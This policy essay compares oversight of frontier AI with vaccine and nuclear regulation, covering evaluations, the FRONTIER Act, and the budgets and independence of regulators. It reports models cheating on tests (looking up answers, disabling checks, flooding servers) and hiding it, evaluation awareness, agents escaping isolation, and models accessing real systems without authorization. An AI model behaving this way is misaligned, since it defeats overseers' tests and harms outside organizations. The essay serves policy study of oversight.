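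Tests for purity could also miss contamination when the sample was too small. Cutter's polio vaccine passed the company's checks for live virus in 1955 before it paralyzed children. If a batch contains an average of one live particle per liter, a laboratory that tests half a liter will miss the virus 61% of the time. After the disaster, the government required larger samples.

A trial with a control group and a stated endpoint (the result that will count as success or failure) can test whether a vaccine works. In June 2020, before any company had results, the FDA announced that a Covid vaccine should reduce disease by at least 50%, so companies could not change the threshold after seeing their data. Pfizer and BioNTech then gave about 43,000 volunteers either their vaccine or a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, they found 8 cases with symptoms and a positive test in the vaccine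 group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were about the same size, so anyone could calculate that the vaccine had prevented roughly 95% of cases (1 − 8/162).

Trials need far more people to detect rare side effects. After RotaShield was found to cause intussusception, a type of bowel blockage, Merck tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, on about 34,000 infants and gave another 34,000 a placebo. Within 42 days of any dose, six vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group developed intussusception. None of the vaccinated infants developed it in the 42 days after the first dose, which had been the dangerous period with RotaShield.

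A trial that finds no cases can only set an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* infants is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* = 3. With 34,000 infants, the trial could rule out a first-dose risk above 3 in 34,000, or about 1 in 11,000. That was just enough to exclude the level of risk seen with RotaShield, which had caused one or two extra cases per 10,000.

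Later surveillance found that the newer vaccines do cause intussusception, in somewhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a risk like that in a trial, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

infants, where *p*₀ is the risk without the vaccine and *p*₁ the risk with it. (The 7.84 comes from the usual limit of a 5% chance of a false alarm.) Without a vaccine, slightly under 1 infant in 100,000 gets intussusception in a given week. If all the extra cases came in the week after one dose, a risk of 1 in 20,000 would require a trial of about 420,000 infants, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 would require about 4.3 million, more than are born in the United States in a year. The FDA licensed the vaccines without knowing about this risk and relied on surveillance to find it.

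Developers can repeat a test of an AI model much more cheaply than a company can recruit infants for a trial. But a million clean runs only show that bad behavior happens fewer than about 3 times in a million. A model that does 100 million tasks a day could still misbehave about 300 times a day. Even that estimate assumes the model behaves the same way for customers as in tests.

### What developers promise

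Most large developers have written a frontier AI framework like the ones California requires. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits the developer to stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, for instance, a model reaches the "critical" level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. This is more specific than "dangerous," but an inspector would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how long to let the model try before concluding that it can't exploit them.

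Developers can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized this change and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since thresholds written two years ago may fit today's models badly. But Anthropic needed no outside approval, whereas a vaccine maker that changed its endpoint halfway through a trial would have to persuade the FDA.

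The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds some outside pressure. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of each risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, leave a safety margin for what they don't know, and report all this to the AI Office. However, each developer proposes its own levels and margin, whereas the AEC itself set the safe dose at the fence.

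### How AI tests mislead

If the AI Office or an American agency did choose the numbers, it would depend on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. These tests can overstate or understate what they measure.

Models sometimes cheat on tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what their employer, CAISI, found when it used an AI tool to search records of its past tests. In some cybersecurity challenges, models had looked up the answers on the internet. In coding tests, some had installed newer versions of the software that already contained the fix, or switched off the checks that would have shown their code was broken. Cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in about the same share on a well-known coding test. On CAISI's internal test of whether models could exploit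 known software flaws, it was at least 4.8%, because models had crashed the server with a flood of traffic instead of using the flaw.

These rates are low, and this kind of cheating makes a model look more skilled than it is, which would push a regulator toward caution. CAISI suggests reading the records, closing the loopholes, and telling the model clearly what it may not do. In July 2026, however, UK AISI reported that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested for this behavior tried to cheat, according to CyberScoop. The models did not reliably admit it when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so an inspector who reads only a model's explanations would miss some of the cheating.

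A test can also make a model look safer than it is. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's own documents. Investigators looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behavior, and in 43% of the audits they linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior or whether the change was for the better. The FDA has never had to deal with this problem, because a vaccine does not behave differently when it is in a trial.

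Finally, a test can be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, the results could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, which are harder to write into a license than a score.

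### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The August risk report is one of the most detailed cases any developer has made that its models are safe enough. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do much in secret, that the bad tendencies it knew about would cause little harm, that it was very unlikely to have missed a severe and widespread problem, and that its monitoring would probably catch some of what remained. It rated the overall risk "low." The previous rating had been "very low," as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

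Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

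That doubt about the methods would matter most to a regulator. Researchers could check the mouse test because they knew which vaccines had protected children, but nobody has a collection of dangerously misaligned frontier models on which to check an alignment test. The nearest substitute is to create a flawed model deliberately and see whether testers notice. In its report, Anthropic draws on its experience with training designed to be adversarial, but concludes from this only that a severe hidden problem is "somewhat unlikely."

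METR also reviewed the part of the report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which has a threshold that sounds easy to test. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, it considered a factor above 2 plausible, although its central estimate was slightly lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

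METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If the developer's license had depended on whether the models had crossed the threshold, both sides could have defended their answer.

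Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors, which is plausible. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several reasonable interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement.

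*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because developers' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists can debate it and eventually agree on standards. The history of reactor safety supports this order, but it also shows that governments sometimes act before scientists agree.

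### The FRONTIER Act's standard

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte of California, would have private bodies assess the largest developers. The Commerce Department would license these independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill considers the level acceptable if the developer has done enough mitigation "to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe matches the one in California's SB 53.

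In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution would have cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose the model also brings benefits worth $5 billion. The expected damage without the precaution is $1 billion. The benefits are five times that, so the model meets the standard without the precaution, even though the precaution is worth its cost. An IVO's report would list only the corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels," so the IVO would have no clear basis for requesting the precaution.

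The developer could let the chance of disaster rise to almost 5% and still pass. If the model's benefits were worth $50 billion, the chance could rise to almost 50%. Negligence law is better than this standard because it tests whether a particular precaution was worth taking. Combining the standard with a liability shield could therefore remove a reason to take worthwhile precautions without replacing it.

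The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, and it approves cancer drugs that would be far too toxic to treat a headache. But the person who takes the drug gets most of the benefit and most of the risk, and the FDA can measure both in the same trial. A model's benefits go largely to its customers and its developer, while a disaster could hurt anyone. Nuclear law does not let the benefits to a reactor's owner justify endangering the neighbors. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC must ensure adequate protection of the public without considering the cost.

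It is also unclear what an inspector would measure. "Anticipated" benefits could include cures that do not yet exist. One IVO might put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%, and no existing test could show which was right. Under the bill, each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the department would have to find them adequate before granting a license. Two IVOs could therefore use different tests on the same model.

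Obernolte's standard has some advantages. It allows for the risk that a useful technology will carry, and it leaves the technical details to officials who can update them. The AEC began with an equally vague standard, "without undue risk," and later specified doses and temperatures. But its siting rule came eight years after the 1954 Act, and its final design criteria seventeen years after. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. Those requirements could be better than nothing, but they would probably be mostly about procedures.

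### What could replace distance and containment?

The AEC licensed reactors long before it had good answers to these questions, so one could argue that an AI regulator need not wait for them either. Supporters of waiting can reply that distance and containment gave the public a margin of safety that did not depend on predicting the accident. Three Mile Island supports this reply. It is weaker for the large reactors of the late 1960s. The AEC knew that a meltdown might break their containment but licensed them anyway, relying on emergency cooling that it had not yet seen work.

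AI has also had a safety margin, because models have not been capable enough to do the worst things. METR's reviewers relied on that margin when they agreed that the risk was low. It shrinks as models become more capable, just as the containment building's margin shrinks as reactors get larger. METR had difficulty setting an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, so testers can't easily tell how much margin is left.

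Some other protections would limit the harm whatever the model tried to do, and an inspector could test them without understanding its goals:

| Protection | Test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation during testing | Try to reach the internet from inside | The model finds a route the inspector missed |
| Monitoring | Plant 100 known bad actions and count how many the monitors catch | The model does something unlike the planted examples |
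| Filters against misuse | Send forbidden requests every day | Users find new ways to ask |
| Security of the model's weights | Hire experts to try to steal them | A foreign government has better thieves |
| Ability to shut the model off | Hold an unannounced drill and time it | Someone has copied the model |

Simple checks like these could have caught several recent failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. An inspector could have discovered this by trying to open a web page. Finding the incidents afterward was much harder. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed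 one of the four. Its next search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

The filters had a similar problem. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, that was relevant to its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A daily test with a few forbidden requests might have revealed the gap within a day or two.

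Testers also have to want isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the limits of the test, affecting real people and organizations. UK AISI has since stopped allowing internet access in such tests, which protects the public even if nobody learns why the model behaved as it did.

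A containment building has two advantages that software isolation lacks. First, a reactor does not look for weak points in the wall, whereas OpenAI's agents found their way out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face. Second, a reactor can do its job while sealed, because only steam or hot water has to leave the building. A model is useful largely because it can read people's files, run programs and use the internet, so the developer has to remove much of the isolation when releasing it.

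After that, the closest equivalent to distance is limiting what the model can reach. A regulator could keep new models away from power grids and hospital systems at first, or give a few customers access before everyone else, much as the AEC let Fermi 1 raise its power in steps. Developers that publish their models' weights can't do this, because anyone can copy the weights and run the model without the filters.

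## Expertise, staff and money

An agency that barred a new model from hospitals and power grids would eventually have to decide when to allow its use there. To decide, it would need staff who understand the model well enough to notice when the developer is wrong.

### The AEC's laboratories

The AEC began with a big advantage in expertise over the companies it licensed, because the government had developed the technology in secret during and after the Second World War. AEC laboratories in Illinois, Tennessee and Idaho had built and run early versions of most of the designs that companies wanted to sell. When the advisory committee questioned the safety of Fermi 1, it could draw on the AEC's own experience of a breeder reactor meltdown.

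However, few of these experts worked as regulators. The laboratories answered to the side of the AEC that developed reactors, and the licensing staff had to ask that side for the safety research they wanted.

The advantage had also shrunk by the late 1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse were selling reactors much larger than any the government had run, and orders were coming in faster than the AEC could hire people to review them. According to the NRC's official history, the regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600%. The average employee therefore had more than four times as much to do. Reviewers had less time for each reactor, yet a construction permit took more than eighteen months to review in 1970, up from about a year in 1965.

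### The Cutter incident

Vaccine regulators were in a weaker position in the spring of 1955. The federal office that licensed vaccines, the Laboratory of Biologics Control, was a single laboratory inside one of the NIH's research institutes.

The government laboratory had tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine carefully during the 1954 field trial, when nobody could use a batch until the manufacturer, Salk and the laboratory had all tested it. This mattered because two of the first six batches that the government tested failed, and two more had failed the manufacturers' own tests, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The trial's advisers postponed it for four weeks to find out more.

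The triple testing stopped when the vaccine went on sale. On April 12, 1955, the trial's evaluators announced that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed six manufacturers that afternoon. One of them shipped its first doses less than four hours after getting its license, according to an August 1955 Harper's article. The laboratory released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records, as it normally did for vaccines. It had finished its own tissue culture test on only about half of the batches and a test in monkeys on six. The tissue culture test was the more sensitive of the two for detecting live virus.

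The records were also incomplete, because a manufacturer sent them only for the batches it wanted to sell. If a company made ten batches and found live virus in four, the government would see only the six clean records and think the process was reliable. The Public Health Service learned afterward that manufacturers had quite often found live virus at a stage when their process should have killed all of it.

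On April 25, officials heard that a child in Chicago had become paralyzed about a week after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company. Five more cases came in from California the next day. On April 27 the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, which it did at once. The government then investigated all six manufacturers and suspended the national vaccination program for a time.

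By late May officials had counted 69 polio cases, 59 of them with some paralysis, among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine. That was 17 cases per 100,000 people in a month, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 for the other manufacturers' vaccines. In 43 of the 55 paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. Parents and siblings of vaccinated children also caught the disease.

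The final count was much higher. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed more than 250 cases to the company's vaccine. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* reports around 164 people paralyzed and 10 dead. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, also gives 10 deaths but says that 200 children were permanently disabled.

Time's *Cutter Verdict* quotes the government inquiry's finding that the live virus got through because of "fundamental weaknesses" in the Public Health Service's own safety tests. Surgeon General Leonard Scheele said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. A California jury later found that the company had not been negligent but made it pay two families anyway, because its vaccine had given children the disease it was supposed to prevent. A full liability shield would have stopped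 the courts from compensating victims after the regulator had failed them.

The Division of Biologics Standards, which took over that year, had seven laboratories instead of one. The Public Health Service added senior scientists and began sending experts into factories during production. It also made its testing guidelines binding.

But it chose to have its scientists study what each test could detect and check that companies ran it properly. It would put little effort into repeating the companies' tests, because it thought repeating them would add little safety. A small AI agency could copy this approach, since it could never repeat all of a developer's testing.

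### Budgets and staff today

The successors to these two regulators are now large, and the companies they regulate pay for much of their work. The figures for the NRC, the FDA's biologics center and the EU AI Office are rounded and date from around 2025.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Share paid by industry fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | More than $900 million | About 2,800 | About 85% |
| FDA's biologics center | More than $500 million | More than 1,000 | About half |
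| UK AISI | $80 million to $90 million | More than three times CAISI's | None |
| CAISI | About $15 million | Less than a third of UK AISI's | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 | None |

The range for UK AISI comes from two comparisons. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, counting a loan that raised CAISI's total to about $15 million. ABC News leaves out the loan and describes CAISI's $10 million as about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Both comparisons imply roughly the same budget for UK AISI.

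The NRC's budget is about sixty times CAISI's, but the NRC also has much more to oversee. It is responsible for 95 large reactors, as well as fuel plants, nuclear waste and the radioactive material that hospitals use. If it spent its whole budget on reactors, it would have about $10 million for each. CAISI has about $2.5 million for each of the six American companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety pact in September 2026. By that measure the gap is closer to four to one, which is still wide because a reactor's design changes slowly, while an AI developer may release several new models in a year.

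The biologics center also has duties besides licensing vaccines, such as regulating blood products and gene therapies, so only part of its money and staff is comparable. The same is true of the EU AI Office, where only some employees supervise the developers of the most capable models. Many others promote European AI or work on other parts of the AI Act.

### Where CAISI's money comes from

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other third of the center's money, $5 million, is temporary. It is half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

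The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated what the center would need to do the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A limited version that could run basic tests and write basic standards would cost $26 million a year. A fully equipped one would cost up to $84 million. About $25 million of the larger budget would go to developing tests and standards, $14 million to running tests and following the field, $10 million to working with industry and other governments, and $3.5 million to bringing AI researchers into government. The rest would go to managers, support staff, overhead, contractors and computing.

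IFP's estimate could be far off, because IFP supports a larger budget and based the figure on interviews and staffing at similar organizations. But even the $84 million would cover only tests, advice and voluntary standards. A licensing agency would also need inspectors, lawyers and people to process applications, and it would have to defend its decisions in court.

Several proposals would raise the center's budget:

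| Proposal | Yearly amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | A request to Congress |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Not introduced as of mid-2026 |
| IFP's fully equipped center | Up to $84 million | A think tank's estimate |

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the center into law for five years and authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. The center would get no money under this authorization until a separate spending law provided it, and that law could provide less than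 the authorized amount.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, at a hearing in July that the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, nearly five times what the bill provides. There are two accounts of why the bill provides so little. According to FedScoop, Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million during the committee's debate, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer's sources said lawmakers couldn't formally introduce such amendments because a House rule bars new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Neither party seems to have objected much to the larger figure, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it.

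The bill would authorize less than the president requested, even though the White House prepared its request before the first Mythos model and GPT-5.5 showed how good AI had become at cyberattacks. The administration could also find money without waiting for Congress. NIST, the center's parent, has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. Giving the center another $69 million would take about 9% of that flexible money away from other NIST programs.

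### What the centers produce

Spending more on testers is worthwhile only if they find problems. The best available comparison of UK AISI and CAISI comes from the OpenAI and Anthropic safety documents mentioned earlier, which credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with any. The comparison is fairer because both centers had the chance to study models from the same two developers.

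Still, it covers only a few documents, and the developers decided what to put in them. CAISI may have found flaws that it reported privately or that the government classified. Some of its work has also gone unpublished since June, when the administration stopped it from releasing its assessments of models. A count of published findings therefore probably understates what CAISI knows.

There is also good evidence that CAISI's staff are skilled. Transformer reports that they are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical experts in Washington. Paul Christiano, who leads the center's work on AI safety, used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. CAISI's search of its old test records for cheating, described earlier, was careful and revealed faults in its own results.

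The two views are compatible. A few excellent researchers can design a good test, but they may not have time to run it on every new model, read thousands of pages of results and try other attacks. UK AISI has more people for this work and more money per person. It also has closer ties to the rest of its government. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

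CAISI has tried to make up for its small size by working with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, supplied much of the capacity. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

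Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. A regulator could use this result because it points to a specific weakness in the models' safeguards that developers could fix.

The partnership also shows the limits of relying on outside capacity. The two sides announced it in February 2025 and published their first benchmark twenty months later. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the questions had to be new to the models, since models can learn the answers to widely shared tests. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025. If a test decided whether Meta got a license, the agency would have to keep anyone at Meta from seeing the questions.

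### Pay

Federal pay makes it hard for any agency to hire AI experts. According to Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, most federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, and the few on the senior executive scale could earn up to $250,600. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. New employees may also have to sell their shares in AI companies, which for many researchers would cost far more than the difference in salary.

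Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, and wants the government to test AI and use more of it. But Kratsios made the same complaint to Congress, and few people on either side seem to dispute it.

The House bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. CAISI's current budget would cover about 43 technical employees at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, including overhead, if it paid for nothing else. Fifteen better-paid experts would make a big difference to a center that size, but less to the fully equipped center, whose main programs would need about 150 people.

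Higher pay would narrow the gap but not close it, so the center also needs other ways to attract and keep researchers. Some will take a large pay cut to work on an important problem, especially if they get access to models that few outsiders can study. They are less likely to stay if officials ignore their findings. CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent director. The White House removed one director within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned within months.

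Kratsios suggested "tours of duty," in which experts from industry spend a year or two in government. This would keep the agency's knowledge current, since skills in this field may be obsolete after two years. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. That might suit an agency that needs help installing software, but an inspector who works for a developer the rest of the year would have a conflict of interest.

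### Computing power

Testing a model properly takes a lot of computing power because its first answer rarely shows the most it can do. Testers try different instructions and tools, give it more time, and repeat hard tasks many times. IFP budgets computing at about 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million a year at the fully equipped center. The developers can spend far more on testing a single model.

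A developer can solve part of this problem by letting the government use its model for free. The government then depends on the developer for its equipment. That may be fine for routine tests, but it gives the developer some control over how many tests the government can run and a record of what the government tried. Some tests also require secret information about weapons and must run on computers cleared for classified work. Mahmood reports that such computers are scarce across the government and that the shortage has delayed or ended other AI projects.

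One solution would resemble the AEC's arrangement. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, perhaps the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts. That department inherited the AEC's laboratories. The move could give a small staff much better equipment, but the AEC's licensing staff found that a laboratory in the same agency does not necessarily work on the regulator's questions.

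### Access to unreleased models

Money and computers wouldn't help an agency that has no access to the model. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to it. CAISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements, and the House bill would keep them voluntary.

The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using what a developer shared with the center to regulate the developer's related activities. The center could not publish the information without the developer's permission. Developers will tell a testing center more if they don't expect the information to be used against them, which is a sensible reason for these limits. Airlines and pilots report many near misses to the government under a similar promise.

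Under a liability shield, though, the rule could seriously hinder enforcement. If the center found during a voluntary test that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the agency responsible for the shield's safety conditions could not base an order on that finding. It would have to discover the flaw again itself, using staff and computers it might not have. Congress could avoid this by limiting the promise to information that the developer didn't already have a legal duty to provide.

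Access also has to cover more than the finished model. The government laboratory in 1955 had samples of Cutter's vaccine and records for the batches on sale, but it missed the problem because it had not asked about the batches that failed. An AI agency could make the same mistake if a developer gave it the final model and good test results but left out ten earlier versions that had behaved badly. Those versions might show that the developer had trained the final model to pass the test instead of fixing the problem.

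### Could developers pay for their regulator?

If Congress won't provide enough money, it could charge the developers. A fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, or $14 million for each of the six companies in the September pact. That is 0.07% of annual sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year. A licensing agency three times as expensive would cost that developer about 0.2%.

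The FDA turned to fees when its budget was short. In the early 1990s its commissioner, David Kessler, promised the biologics center 50 new reviewers and admitted that this was "all we can get out of the budget right now," Pink Sheet reported. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing new drugs and biological products, including some vaccines. The fees paid for many more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million.

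In return for the fees, the FDA agrees to review most applications by a deadline. It renegotiates its goals with the industry every five years, when the law authorizing the fees is due to expire. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the problem was the deadline more than the fee, and an AI law could impose fees without deadlines.

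The NRC's fees work differently. By law it must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain activities that Congress funds. It charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus about $300 for every hour its staff spend on a company's application. The company pays whether or not the NRC approves it. Companies lobby Congress for a smaller NRC budget, but no single company can punish the agency by refusing to pay.

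This is the better model for AI, with two changes. First, a fixed yearly fee based on sales or on the computing power used in training would work better than hourly charges, which give a developer a reason to complain about every additional test. Second, the agency would need a reserve, because it would have very few payers. If one of six equal payers went bankrupt or merged with another, the agency could suddenly lose a sixth of its income, perhaps just when it most needed to be strict with the others. Taxpayers would still have to fund some of the work, such as testing Chinese models, whose developers would not be paying fees.

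Donations would be much riskier than fees. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP favors this because the foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects that the government is bad at running. That may be a reasonable way for a testing center without legal powers to attract talent. But a company can stop donating whenever it dislikes a finding, so an agency that issues licenses should not depend on such a foundation for its inspectors.

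## Independence from industry and politics

An agency with secure funding can still go easy on an industry, because its leaders want the industry to grow or because they could lose their jobs for being strict. Both older regulators lacked independence at first, and the government eventually gave each one's licensing work to a different agency.

### What the AEC hid about emergency cooling

Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes the AEC as a promoter, subsidizer, supplier, inspector and enforcer at the same time. The conflict between these jobs became serious in the late 1960s, when the safety of large reactors came to depend on emergency cooling and the AEC had little evidence that the cooling would work.

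Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to test it on a small working reactor in Idaho. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the period, weak management, a design change and a lack of money kept delaying the project. The licensing staff complained, but the AEC moved money from this and other safety research to its breeder reactor program. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, considered breeders a national priority.

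The 1970 and 1971 tests in which emergency water ran out through a broken pipe were preparation for that experiment. The mock core was only nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and the mock-up also differed from a real reactor in design, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But about 90% of the water missed the core, which nobody had predicted, and this result cast doubt on the calculations behind every license.

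The AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it was legally required to keep "fully and currently informed." The news would have been inconvenient because power companies wanted faster licensing, opponents were challenging several plants, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Two of the staff's cooling specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against the criteria because they thought the computer models were too uncertain to base licensing on.

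News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless," and critics demanded that the AEC stop licensing reactors and close the eleven already running. Opponents also raised the issue in hearings on individual plants. In one case, which later went to a federal appeals court (1974 ruling, on Justia), the AEC's licensing board put the cooling objections on hold because they challenged the AEC's general criteria. In November 1971 the AEC announced a single hearing on those criteria that would apply to every plant.

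The hearing began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Four reactor manufacturers, eighteen power companies and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups took part, along with the AEC's staff. Daniel Ford (1974) of the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that AEC employees sat on the hearing board. The AEC was therefore judging its own rule, but its critics could question its witnesses in public.

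The AEC's experts were divided. Philip Rittenhouse, an engineer at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, testified that he and many colleagues had doubts about the criteria. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, had expressed similar doubts to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger. Weinberg lost his job in 1973. He later recalled that Representative Chet Holifield had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. In 1957 Holifield had wanted to bar the AEC from licensing a reactor if its safety committee objected.

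In December 1973 the AEC issued its final rule, which lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and required more cautious assumptions in the calculations. The 1978 experiment on a working reactor suggested that the AEC had been closer to the truth than many of its critics, but the AEC had given people good reason not to believe it by hiding the early tests.

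### Splitting the agency

Schlesinger had tried to change the AEC from inside. In October 1971 he told industry leaders that they should not expect it to fight their political battles and that it would act as a "referee." By then few critics trusted it to act as one. Nixon also wanted a separate licensing agency, but he wanted it because he hoped, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, that it would license reactors faster.

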